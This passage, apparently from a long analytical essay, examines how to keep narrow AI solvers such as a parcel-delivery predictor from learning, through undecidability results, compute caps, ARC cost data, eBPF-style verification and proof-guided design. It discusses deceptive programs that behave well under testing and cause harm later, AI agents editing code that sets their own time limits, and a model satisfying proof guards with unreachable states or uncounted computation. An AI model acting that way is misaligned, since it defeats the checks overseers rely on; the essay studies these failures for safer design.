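Testing each new version, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, reveals a problem only after the edit. It would be better to know beforehand whether an edit will preserve a safety property, but Gumbau Mezquita argues in a preprint that no algorithm can decide this in general.

He considers a rule that turns each program into its next version, and asks which programs keep the same status, safe or unsafe, after the edit. He assumes that the result of an edit depends only on what the program computes, not on how it is written. Keeping the same safety status is then also a property of what the program computes, so Rice's theorem applies to it whenever some programs keep their status and others don't.

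He then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can predict the result even when people know that the current version is safe. This doesn't follow. In his example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the edit removes every answer except the one for input 0. If the current version is safe, the next one isn't, so a checker that always outputs "no" will be right.

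The stronger conclusion holds for some other edits. Suppose a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for input 0, and the next version treats each input n as the current version treats n + 1. The next version is then safe only if the current version answers input 1, and no algorithm can decide that for every program, even when the program is known to answer input 0. So the safety of some edits can't be predicted in general, but meeting Gumbau Mezquita's conditions doesn't guarantee that an edit is one of them.

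Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that automatic certification can last only once a system has stopped changing what it computes. This is too strong for some systems. Suppose the parcel program rewrites its formula every night, but a fixed outer layer raises any prediction below 1 hour to 1, lowers any above 200 to 200, and answers 48 if the formula takes too long. The company can prove that the whole system will never predict more than 200 hours, whatever the formula becomes. He regards this kind of containment as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness, which is fair, but the sacrifice matters little for a parcel predictor. He also accepts that his result doesn't mean that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

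He also argues that people can't avoid the problem by having one AI system supervise another, because a supervisor that could fully audit a general system would have to be general itself and would then need its own supervisor. This matters less if the supervisor only has to enforce a simple limit, as the outer layer does.

### Improvement with people in charge

A ban on self-modification need not stop AI systems from improving, because people can make or approve the changes. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that researchers should build AI to work with them on AI research instead of trying to replace them. They expect this to be faster as well as safer, since people and AI currently have different strengths and people can steer the work at each step. This is a position paper with no experiments, so the claim about speed is a prediction.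 They also expect the collaboration, if it succeeds, to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, so they are proposing a safer route to self-improvement rather than a permanent alternative to it.

Relying on people can also limit the search. Yang (2026) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, that AI training methods are limited to the algorithms that human researchers can find and explore. He reports that automated search can cover more configurations of learning algorithms than researchers could explore by hand. If so, requiring people to come up with every change would exclude some good designs. Requiring them only to approve changes should exclude fewer, but they would have little time to examine each candidate if the search produced thousands.

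Drexler claims that strongly self-modifying agents will lose their practical value even as they become easier to build. He argues that AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, benchmarks and training algorithms, and that none of them needs an agent that can do everything. He says that putting all this work inside one self-transforming agent would make the agent harder to build without simplifying the work. He sees such agents as possible products of AI development, but not necessary parts of it.

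The Darwin Gödel Machine is some evidence against this, because its improved agents were better at making further improvements. But Drexler doesn't deny that AI can speed up AI development. He could treat the improved agents as development tools and release only frozen solvers built with them. He notes that whether people call a process self-modification depends partly on where they draw the system's boundary. They will call it self-modification if new code automatically replaces the old inside the program, and an upgrade if a central developer tests and releases the new code.

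So a company could comply with a ban on self-modifying solvers while its development system improved without limit. The parcel program would stay fixed between monthly releases, but each release would come from a more capable development system. To keep general learners out of those releases, the company itself would have to set the limits on the search space and make sure the development system couldn't change them.

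## Capping compute

A compute cap is the easiest restriction to write down, because it is only a number. The courier company could require its parcel program to finish within 50 arithmetic operations without deciding what counts as learning. However, the cap excludes learners only if they need much more computing than the job does, and the simplest learners do not need much more.

### What a cap limits

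A cap on steps counts basic operations, such as additions and memory reads, so it means the same on every machine. A cap on time is easier to enforce, but a machine that is twice as fast can run twice as many steps under the same cap. A cap on memory can cover the working space a program uses during a run, the data it keeps between runs, or both.

These caps apply to each run of the solver, and the designer's search has a separate budget. In *SeaEvo*, for example, each search ran for 100 generations, and the researchers tracked its spending on language models. Such a budget limits how many programs the designer can try but not what those programs do, so the search could still return a program that runs for a week. A designer could also use months of computing to find a program that finishes in a microsecond.

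### Counting operations

Without its constant term, the fixed parcel formula needs ten multiplications and nine additions per parcel, or 19 operations. The self-correcting formula also applies the least-mean-squares rule, which takes one subtraction to find the error, one multiplication by the step size, ten multiplications by the measurements and ten additions to the coefficients. These 22 extra operations bring the total to 41.

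Engineers usually leave some slack in a cap. The fourfold allowance used in AutoML-Zero would set the cap at 76 operations, which leaves plenty of room for the self-correcting formula. Even a cap of 30 could allow it, because the program makes its prediction when a parcel leaves and corrects itself when the parcel arrives. If the company counts these as two runs, they take 19 and 22 operations, and only a cap of 19, 20 or 21 would allow the prediction and block the correction.

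A larger solver doesn't make the gap much wider. As a rule of thumb, training a neural network on one example takes about three times as much arithmetic as running it once.

More capable learners do cost more. These are rough counts for programs that could predict delivery times:

| Program | Operations per parcel |
|---|---|
| Fixed formula | 19 |
| Self-correcting formula | 41 |
| Kalman version of the self-correcting formula | 460 |
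| Recurrent network with 256 numbers in its state | 136,000 |
| Closest match among 10,000 past deliveries | 300,000 |
| Refitting the formula with 100 passes over 10,000 deliveries | 41 million |

For a job this small, a cap of 100 operations would allow the first two programs and exclude the rest, including the more general learners that people have most reason to worry about, such as the recurrent network and the closest-match table. A cap works much less well for a bigger job. If the company also wanted to read addresses from photographs, and a fixed network needed 10 million operations to do it, a cap of 20 million would allow everything in the table except the refitting.

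A learner can also spread its work over many runs. The program could store past deliveries and apply the correction rule to one of them each time a parcel arrives, instead of refitting the formula all at once. That takes 22 operations for the new parcel and 41 for the stored one, which is within the cap of 100. After 10,000 parcels, the program would have made a full pass over its records. A cap on memory between runs, such as the 100 bytes considered earlier, would prevent this.

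Caps also work well for excluding long deliberation. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning to solve one ARC puzzle, while a version designed to think for longer used 138,000. A cap of 1,000 tokens would have ruled out the longer version and still allowed the 96-token solution, though harder puzzles may need the extra reasoning.

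### Limits based on the human brain

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed limiting an AI's hardware and software so that it could do no more than a person. They wanted to make a general system weak enough to control. The courier company wants a system that isn't general, but many of the same limits could apply to both.

They would limit the system's storage to far less than the brain's. They cite Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that ten million bits would be practicable for a machine that imitates a person in conversation. They regard more than 10 gigabytes as unsafe because that is roughly the size of the compressed text of English Wikipedia. Working memory would hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term storage. The system would also have to wait before responding to a complex image and take longer over decisions with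 more possible outcomes.

They don't think a limit on operations is enough by itself. They cite an estimate that the brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations per second, but evolution may not have found the most efficient methods. An AI with better algorithms could therefore do more than a person does with the same number of operations.

A learner may need very little storage. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a neural network with 76,000 parameters. For each ARC puzzle, it starts with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone. It solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of the benchmark. At 32 bits each, its parameters take up about 2.4 million bits, a quarter of Turing's figure. Training needs more working memory than this and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a graphics card, so a one-minute time limit would stop it, but a limit on stored parameters would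 not.

The proposal includes no experiments, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that a system under such heavy constraints may be unable to show general intelligence. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), a later analysis, notes that the proposal tunes artificial hardware to match human hardware. For a narrow solver, a better guide is what the task requires. The parcel formula's ten coefficients take up 640 bits, so even a cap of ten million bits would allow more than 15,000 times the storage they need.

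### Programs that always halt

A cap also makes a program easier to check, at least in theory. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every possible program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that developers should start with a finite set of operations proved to be acceptable, and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof.

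The main example is an ordinary neural network. It performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a machine can run the network on each one and check the answer. It is therefore decidable whether the network ever gives an unacceptable answer, provided people have defined "unacceptable" in a form a machine can apply.

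A language model produces text until it generates an end marker. Nothing ensures that it ever will, so developers stop it after a set number of steps. This limit guarantees that each call ends, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that forces the whole system to a final state.

The argument works only if programs halt and their inputs are limited in size. For any program A, we can write a second program that reads a number n, runs A for n steps, and gives a forbidden answer if A has stopped by then. The second program halts on every input, but it gives the forbidden answer for some n exactly when A eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every A. A fixed cap on steps avoids the problem, because a program capped at 1,000 steps can read only a limited amount of input.

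Capping compute doesn't exclude learners. The self-correcting formula always halts, and Melo and colleagues even recommend networks that train themselves while in use, as long as the training is certain to end. They want to know whether a system's outputs are acceptable, and a learner may produce acceptable outputs.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that Melo and colleagues have solved the problem only for one fixed finite system at a time. A system that modifies itself may change its configuration, so a lasting guarantee would have to cover every configuration it could reach. He relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds across all finite hardware configurations. A machine can check each configuration separately, but there are infinitely many, and a program might misbehave only when it has enough memory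 to finish some long calculation.

This reply is good for systems that can keep growing, but a strict cap prevents growth. If a program and all its data must fit in one megabyte, it has a finite number of possible states, so it is still one fixed finite system however often it rewrites itself. A frozen parcel formula is even simpler because it has only one configuration.

The bigger difficulty is that a decidable question can take far too long to answer. If each of the ten parcel measurements is a 16-bit number, there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. At a billion inputs per second, checking them all would take about 5 × 10³¹ years. Melo and colleagues concede that decidable problems aren't necessarily tractable, and suggest limits nearer to 2⁸⁰ than to 2^1,000,000. But even 2⁸⁰ cases would take 38 years to check on a million machines, each running at that speed. Gumbau Mezquita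 gives the example of chess, which is finite and decidable but has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions.

Finding the parcel formula's largest possible prediction takes about as much work as making one ordinary prediction. The prediction is largest when every measurement with a positive coefficient is at its highest value and every measurement with a negative coefficient is at its lowest. This shortcut depends on the formula's simple structure, and a complicated program with the same cap might not have one.

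### Moving the work to design time

Capping the solver's compute doesn't limit the total compute behind an answer, because the designer can do much of the work in advance. Suppose each of a parcel's ten measurements is rounded to one of ten levels. The designer could calculate a prediction for each of the 10¹⁰ combinations and store them in an 80-gigabyte table. The solver could then look up the right entry with nine multiplications, nine additions and one memory read, for a total of 19 operations, the same as the fixed formula.

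Developers more often store the work as trained weights. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes how entrants in the ARC contest do this. Because the contest limits the compute they may use to solve the test puzzles, they train a network on public puzzles beforehand, then train it further on the test puzzles within the limit. The contest therefore measures what a solver can do under a cap when its designer had much more compute available.

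A table of delivery times is harmless, but trained weights can encode a procedure for learning from a prompt. A tight cap on operations limits this risk because a standard network needs about two operations for each weight it uses, so with 50 operations it could use only about 25 weights. A cap loose enough to run a language model does not limit the risk in this way.

The company could also limit the program's size, which would rule out both the 80-gigabyte table and the language model. But pressure for short programs can favour general methods, as in the earlier examples of the maze solver and Drexler's learning kernel. A cap on size may therefore encourage the designer to build a learner, while a cap on steps encourages it to store the answers.

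### Small programs and fast programs

Researchers have debated the similar question of whether the smallest or the fastest program for a task is safer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that searching for the shortest program could be dangerous because many short programs are powerful optimisers with simple goals of their own. Some of them could work out that behaving well during testing would get them selected. Such a deceptive program does well while the designer scores it and causes harm afterwards.

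A program that simply does the task seems to have a speed advantage over a deceptive one, which also has to spend time working out whether testing is over. This led to the conjecture that the fastest program for a task is never deceptive.

Hubinger argued against the conjecture. He used the smallest circuit, meaning the fixed arrangement of logic gates with the fewest gates, as a stand-in for the fastest program. His argument goes as follows:

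1. Take a set of tasks such as "classify this image using these labelled examples". Assume that the smallest circuit that does well enough on average first learns a model from the examples, then runs it.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the model it learns is deceptive.
3. Combine the tasks into one, which begins by picking one of the originals at random. A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average score on the originals, so the same circuit is still the smallest that does well enough.
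4. The smallest circuit for this single task is therefore sometimes deceptive.

The argument works because the requirement to be small applies to the circuit that does the learning. The model it learns needn't be small or fast, so the conjecture has no bearing on whether that model is safe.

The main objection is that learning wastes time if the designer could have supplied the answers. A lookup table, or a set of direct rules with a switch to choose between them, would be faster. Hubinger replied that a table grows with every task while a learner stays about the same size, so the learner is better once there are enough tasks. His critic accepted that a table can't handle an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected good direct rules to outperform learning. The critic thought people use machine learning when they don't know enough to write such rules, not because it is the fastest method.

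The argument doesn't show how often this would happen, because it assumes that a learner is the smallest solution and that the learner goes wrong on some task. Hubinger also warned that it doesn't apply directly to real machine-learning systems. It is still a reason to doubt that a learner would be safe just because it fits within a compute cap.

Every coefficient stored in a circuit takes up gates, so fixed formulas for the courier company's 100 depots make the circuit larger. An ordinary program can fetch the ten coefficients for one depot in ten memory reads, however many depots there are. The company could therefore discourage learners by tightly capping steps and writable memory, while allowing plenty of read-only storage for fixed coefficients.

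### What a cap costs

The ARC puzzles provide some of the best evidence on how much a compute cap reduces performance, because ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. ARC Prize also runs a contest that limits computing. Dollars are an imperfect measure of computing because prices change, but they allow a rough comparison of very different systems.

The most useful comparisons keep the model the same. The higher of o3's two scores on the original puzzles came from 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of six. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, this raised the cost from $26 to $4,560 per puzzle. A cap of $26 per puzzle would therefore have lowered o3's score by about 12 percentage points.

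The next version, ARC-AGI-2, has harder puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on it at $0.81 per task, and 54% at $31 per task with added software that repeatedly checked and refined its answers. A cap of $1 per task would have ruled out that 23-point gain, although some of it may have come from better use of the model rather than more computing.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) presents a still more expensive system, which led the leaderboard in February 2026. It generates many candidate answers and then judges the reasoning behind them. The results on ARC-AGI-2 up to that point included:

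| Solver | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2025 contest | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 33.6% | $0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with refinement | 54% | $31 |
| Search with judging of reasoning | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Panel of people | 100% | $17 |

The contest entry faced a different set of puzzles from the commercial models, so small differences in the table mean little.

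Results from later in 2026 suggest that the performance lost under a compute cap can shrink quickly. On 4 December, ARC Prize announced that four contest teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports a score of 91.25% using open-source AI and no internet access, almost four times the previous year's winning score. Some of the improvement may have come from better hardware, but the winner did much better than the leaderboard's most expensive systems had in February.

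The pattern is similar on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning contest entry scored 72.56%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in September, at a total cost of $26,000. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later scored 100%, though with a special test setup, so the capped entries haven't overtaken the best commercial systems in general.

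Older puzzles have also become much cheaper to solve. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes an early system that cost about $400 per task and a later one that scored 77.1% for $2.56. By March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash Preview had scored 84.7% on the original puzzles at $0.17 per task. This is good news for a company worried about performance, but a cap that excludes a capable general system one year may allow it the next, so the company would have to keep lowering the cap.

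The contest also provides evidence that caps don't keep learners out. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the puzzles, while the leading entries in 2024 and 2025 trained their networks further on the test puzzles. The later entries were therefore learners operating within a compute limit. Faisal credits the 2026 results partly to adaptation during the test. But ARC is designed to reward learning, so a cap on a parcel predictor might not produce the same result.

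Very little compute can be enough to work out new rules. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which contains no neural network and searches for a short program that explains each puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds on a processor, or roughly 30 billion operations if the processor performs a billion per second. A cap of 50 operations would exclude AlexNot, but almost any cap set in cents per task would allow it.

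### Enforcing the cap

A cap fails if the solver can change or bypass it. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that limited hardware doesn't really restrict an AI that can buy computing power online or alter its own structure. They suggest building in a rule against the AI rewriting its own code, or encrypting the code to make changes harder. They also argue that a system of at most human intelligence couldn't manipulate people into changing the code for it. That argument is unconvincing because people often manipulate one another.

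Melo and colleagues suggest discouraging long runs by subtracting a penalty from the system's reward, such as α × e^(βt) after t seconds. If the reward is at most 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1, the penalty exceeds any possible reward after about 46 seconds. This gives a system that maximises the reward an incentive to stop, but it doesn't stop a system that has come to pursue something else.

AI agents have occasionally tried to edit the code that set their own time limits. An operating system or a separate machine should therefore enforce the cap from outside, counting the solver's steps, stopping it at the limit, and keeping the count where the solver can't change it. The count also has to include work done elsewhere. If the parcel program could send its ten measurements to an online language model, it would use only a few operations itself while another company's computers performed billions,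 so the courier company would also have to block the program's network access.

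## Requiring programs that can be verified

A compute cap takes effect while the solver runs, but a company can also examine a program before running it and accept it only if a machine can prove that it has a stated property. No checker can do this for every program in a general-purpose language, so people usually restrict the language until the proofs become manageable.

### How a restricted language makes checking possible

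Suppose a checker has to show that a program's result never exceeds some limit. If the program adds a number between 0 and 5 to a number between 0 and 10, the checker can calculate that the sum lies between 0 and 15 without trying any inputs. It can work out ranges like this for each line of a program, provided the language excludes features that the method can't handle.

Unbounded loops are the main problem. If a program may keep adding numbers until a condition holds, the checker may be unable to calculate how large the total could get. If the loop can run at most 100 times, the checker can treat it as 100 copies of the same lines. Recursion, in which a function calls itself, causes the same problem and can also use an unpredictable amount of memory. Code that the program writes while it runs doesn't exist yet when the checker runs. The language also needs a fixed list of operations, because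 the checker needs a rule for how each one changes the ranges.

A language is total if every program in it halts on every input. A domain-specific language has operations for only one kind of job. Excel's FlashFill feature, for instance, works out a text edit from a few examples. Ellis, Morales and colleagues explain in *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* that systems like this search through programs made of operations such as joining text and splitting it at a character.

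Total languages and domain-specific languages do not necessarily exclude learners. A total language can include the self-correcting parcel formula because the formula always halts, and a domain-specific language for parcel prediction might well include an operation for updating coefficients.

### A restricted language in daily use

Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or monitor performance. These programs use a restricted language called eBPF. A mistake in kernel code can crash the machine or leak secrets, so a component called the verifier checks each eBPF program before it loads and rejects any it can't prove safe. Linux's developers built the verifier for security, not to exclude learners, but many people already write programs under its restrictions, so it gives some idea of what restricting the space of programs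 does in practice.

According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, a program must always terminate, and it may not read arbitrary memory or memory that has not been written to. A program that handles network traffic must also stay within the packet of data it has received. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* adds that a program may call only the functions listed for its type and use at most 512 bytes of stack (temporary working memory).

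The verifier makes two passes. *SafeBPF* (2024) describes the first, which follows the program's structure and rejects unbounded loops, jumps outside the program and unreachable instructions. The second pass simulates the program along its possible paths and tracks what each register, a slot for one value, could contain. If a register holds a value between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is above 20, the verifier follows one path with a range of 10 to 20 and another with a range of 21 to 30.

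The eBPF verifier tracks the types of values as well as their ranges. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* gives the example of a program that adds two memory addresses. The sum isn't a meaningful address, so the verifier marks it as an ordinary number and rejects any later attempt to read memory through it. To save time, the verifier skips a path if it has already approved a more general version of the same situation.

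Following every path takes a lot of computation, so the verifier stops after examining one million instructions. Before Linux 5.3, it rejected all loops, so programmers had to write out the repeated lines in full. It now accepts a loop if it can confirm that the loop ends, but it checks each pass separately. A loop of 100 passes with 20 instructions each uses 2,000 of the million, or more if the loop contains branches. Users without special privileges are also limited to 4,096 instructions per program.

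Programmers can get around the limit with a tail call, in which one program hands over to another. The verifier checks the two programs separately and applies the limit to each. A designer could split a solver in the same way, so a company that wanted to limit the whole solver would have to count all its parts together.

### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

A checker meant never to approve an unsafe program will reject some safe ones. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers made to eBPF programs in popular projects to satisfy the verifier. The original program was safe in all 72 cases. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to split a program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits. The developers of BMC, which speeds up a widely used data store, had to divide their code into seven programs joined by tail calls. These figures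 don't show how often the verifier rejects safe programs, because the sample includes only programs it had rejected.

Rejection can also depend on details the programmer never sees. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives the example of a correct program that reads a number, adds one to it and returns the last bit. When the compiler translates the program without optimising it, the verifier fails to track which value is an address and reports an invalid memory access. The error message names the instruction where checking stopped, so the programmer still has to work out where the proof went wrong. An automated designer would have the same difficulty, but it could try thousands of variations with little effort.

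Some false rejections are easy to fix. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) tested five safe programs, each with an unsafe operation on a branch that could never run. The standard verifier followed the impossible branch and rejected all five. A modified version detected that no value could lead to that branch and accepted them. The two versions gave the same verdicts on 5,563 existing test cases, so the modification doesn't seem to have made the verifier accept unsafe programs.

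*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that a bug in the verifier can also let unsafe or malicious programs through, and that the verifier's size and frequent changes make it increasingly hard to keep correct. Such bugs are a particular concern for automated design, because a designer that tries millions of candidates may stumble on one.

### Programs that pass every check and still learn

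An eBPF program can store data in a map, a table that remains after the program finishes. *When eBPF Meets Machine Learning* (2024) notes that maps can hold arbitrary data and share it with other programs. The verifier checks that a program uses a map's memory safely, but it has no rule against using the map to store what the program has learned.

At least one published tool takes advantage of this. Oracle's *bpftune using reinforcement learning in bpf* describes a program that tunes network settings. The program used to follow a fixed rule: if a remote machine had lost packets, it chose BBR, a method of controlling how fast a computer sends data. The developers replaced this rule with reinforcement learning, which they say learns "all the time", needs no training beforehand and is easy to implement in eBPF. The program decides only how to send data, but a ban on online learning would forbid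 what it does.

The self-correcting parcel formula should pass as well. eBPF has no arithmetic for fractions, so the program would store each coefficient as a whole number of millionths. The coefficient of 0.05 for distance becomes 50,000. With a step size of one millionth, the correction in these units is the error times the measurement, which takes no loops to compute. For the earlier parcel that travels 400 kilometres and arrives 4 hours late, the program adds 4 × 400 = 1,600 and stores 51,600 in a map.

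The limit on instructions might not exclude more capable learners either. The recurrent network with 256 numbers in its state needs about 136,000 operations per parcel. Even at several instructions per operation, that is probably under a million instructions. The programmer would have to convert the network to whole numbers and keep its 2,048-byte state in a map, because it won't fit on the stack. A language doesn't need to be Turing complete for this, as *A flow-based IDS using Machine Learning in eBPF* (2021) points out, because decision trees and neural networks can run without loops.

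Learning can also take place outside the verified program, since ordinary programs can write to maps too. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) recommends keeping models and other complicated reasoning outside the kernel, and having the verified program read their decisions from a map and apply them. The verified program could then pass a test for whether it changes its own parameters, even though another program changes them.

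### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some AI researchers want to extend verification to far more powerful systems. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that people run only systems that come with a machine-checkable proof that they meet their specification. Powerful AI would find both the program and the proof. People wouldn't have to trust this AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a small, simple program can do it. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope that AI can extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

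Requiring verification would suit the proposal to restrict a search space, because the designer could be as capable as people liked provided every solver had to pass the checker. But somebody has to decide what the proof should establish. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), sets out what this requires in a framework with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to that world model.

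Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to mathematical models, while the threats that worry people are physical. To prove that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything harmful, someone would need a formal definition of harm and a precise model of how a new molecule affects the human body. Nobody has either, and Dickson doesn't expect AI to supply them soon enough to help.

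Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model. They suggest that the model should represent its own uncertainty, so that the proof covers a range of ways the world might behave. Nora Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) similarly argues that a guarantee can be useful without a perfect model of the world. This is a fair reply for well-understood machinery, but it is much weaker for the DNA example, where a model broad enough to include the truth might be too broad to prove anything.

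The objection about physical models matters less for a ban on learners. Whether a program writes to a certain part of memory is a fact about its code, so proving it requires a model of the computer but not of the human body. The objection about specifications still applies, because "doesn't learn" has to be defined in a form a machine can check. Specifications can be hard to write even for ordinary software. Grouwstra (2020), in *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example*, observes that in traditional program synthesis they were often about as hard to write as the program itself.

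### Using proofs to filter candidates

In the approach described so far, a checker accepts or rejects a program after the designer finishes it. Proofs can also guide the search from the beginning. Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, had language models design algorithms and prove facts about them in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Each algorithm had to find the highest-scoring string of n bits by submitting strings and seeing only their scores. The system never compared the algorithms by running them.

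The language model first describes a design in words, then writes it in Lean. It must prove that the design passes a series of checks, which Lehre calls guards. For example, the algorithm must be able to submit any string at any step, and it must differ from random search. Finally, the model must prove an upper limit on the average number of submissions the algorithm needs, and this limit must be lower than the one for the algorithm the model started from.

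Twelve of 15 runs with leading models completed all the stages. One run, on a new puzzle about a cycle whose order is hidden, produced an algorithm that needs roughly n² submissions, up to a constant factor, while a standard evolutionary algorithm needs exponentially many. When Lehre removed the stages, the same model returned a close copy of random search. The stages may therefore have helped, although the model also lost some of its proof-writing tools in that comparison.

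The runs also produced correct proofs that didn't show what they were meant to show. An early guard required the algorithm to have some state in which it behaved differently from random search. A model satisfied this by adding states that the algorithm could never reach, so Lehre changed the guard to count only reachable ones. In two other runs, the model proved that an algorithm needed only a small number of submissions to solve a problem believed to have no fast solution. The algorithm used its submissions to discover the problem's structure, then solved it with a calculation that had no length limit and that the proof didn't count.

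Some good candidates also failed verification. In two runs with weaker, openly available models, the design did differ from random search, but the models couldn't prove it in thousands of attempts. A designer that keeps only proven programs will therefore lose some good ones, and how many depends on how well it can write proofs.

Lehre's filter is almost the opposite of a ban on learners. One guard, Adaptiveness, requires the algorithm's later submissions to depend on earlier scores. In the puzzle about the cycle, the algorithm infers the hidden order from its scores, stores it and then submits the answer, so the proof of its efficiency is about how quickly it learns.

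### What to verify in order to exclude learning

The Adaptiveness guard checks whether changing one score can change the submission after next. A company that wants programs that don't learn could reverse the guard, but a program that fails this check could still store the score, ignore it for two steps and use it on the third. A proof that the program learns nothing therefore has to cover every later output.

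The ban on online learning came in three versions, each stricter than the last. Each suggests a property to verify, and the company could check any of these properties on its own.

The easiest property to check is that the program never writes to its parameters. The company can put the parameters in read-only memory or confirm that no instruction writes to them. A recurrent network that learns by updating its internal state still passes this check.

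**The program keeps no state.** A checker can verify this by confirming that the program has no writable storage that persists after a run. The rule also excludes harmless programs, such as a formula that counts how many parcels it has handled. The attack detector described in *A flow-based IDS* would fail too, because it classifies each packet based on everything that came before it in the same connection.

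**The output depends only on the current input.** Under this rule, a program can store any data, provided the data never affect an answer. Checking the rule means comparing pairs of runs to show that the prediction for the same parcel is the same after any two histories. Security researchers call a similar property noninterference, and use it to show that secret data can't influence public output. A practical checker tracks stored data through the program and rejects the program if any of the data might reach the answer. A simple checker will also reject some programs that follow the rule, such as one that adds a stored number to its prediction and then subtracts it again.

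These examples show where the properties come apart:

| Program | Parameters never written | Keeps no state | Output depends only on current input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula that counts parcels | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Fixed formula with a cache of its own past answers | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Recurrent network that learns in its state | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Formula whose coefficients another program rewrites | Passes | Passes | Fails |
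| Frozen language model with no randomness, and past deliveries in its prompt | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The cache passes the last test because it only makes the program faster. A simple checker would probably reject it because the program reads the answer from storage. The company would need to prove that each stored answer matches the formula's result.

For the parcel predictor, the third property seems best. It allows logs and counters, and it blocks any influence from past deliveries that doesn't arrive through the input. The company can exclude the language model by defining the input as exactly ten numbers, each with a fixed meaning, instead of a whole prompt. Even then, somebody might later replace one of the ten with the depot's average delay over the past week. The proof would still be correct, but the predictions would again depend on recent deliveries.

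### The cost in program length

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in *On the Size of Machines* that a total language can require enormously longer programs than a general one.

For any total language that can express lookup tables, we can list all the programs of up to a billion characters. For simplicity, we assume that they take and return whole numbers. We can then write a program D in a general-purpose language. Given the number i, D finds the i-th program on the list, runs it on i and adds one to its answer. If the list has fewer than i programs, D returns 0. D always halts, because every program it runs does.

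D gives a different answer from the first program when the input is 1, from the second when the input is 2, and so on, so no program on the list computes the same function as D. The total language can still compute that function, since D returns 0 for all but a finite number of inputs and a lookup table could hold the rest, but any such program must be more than a billion characters long. D itself needs only an interpreter for the total language and the number one billion, which might take 10,000 characters. Changing the billion to 10¹⁰⁰ would add only a few characters to D and make the gap far larger. By Blum's theorem, the gap can exceed any computable function of the shorter program's length.

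These gaps in program length hardly affect a solver with a compute cap. If a general program is sure to finish within 1,000 steps, a total language can imitate it with a loop that carries out one step at a time and stops after 1,000. The extra code is a small interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the program. The enormous gaps arise only for programs whose running time has no limit that the total language can express briefly. A parcel formula takes the same 19 operations in either kind of language. False rejections by the checker are likely to be a much bigger problem.

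### The gain in search speed

A smaller language can also make the search easier. Suppose a solver is a sequence of six operations, and ignore which values each one acts on. The 65 operations in AutoML-Zero allow 65⁶, or about 75 billion, sequences, while ten operations allow a million. If those ten include everything the job needs, the designer has about 75,000 times fewer programs to try.

Ellis and colleagues measured how much a well-chosen vocabulary can help. Their system, which they presented in 2018, starts with basic operations. As it solves practice tasks, it looks for pieces of code that its solutions share and adds them to the language as new operations. It also trains a neural network to suggest which operations a given task is likely to need. They tested the system on new tasks in three areas, with and without each part:

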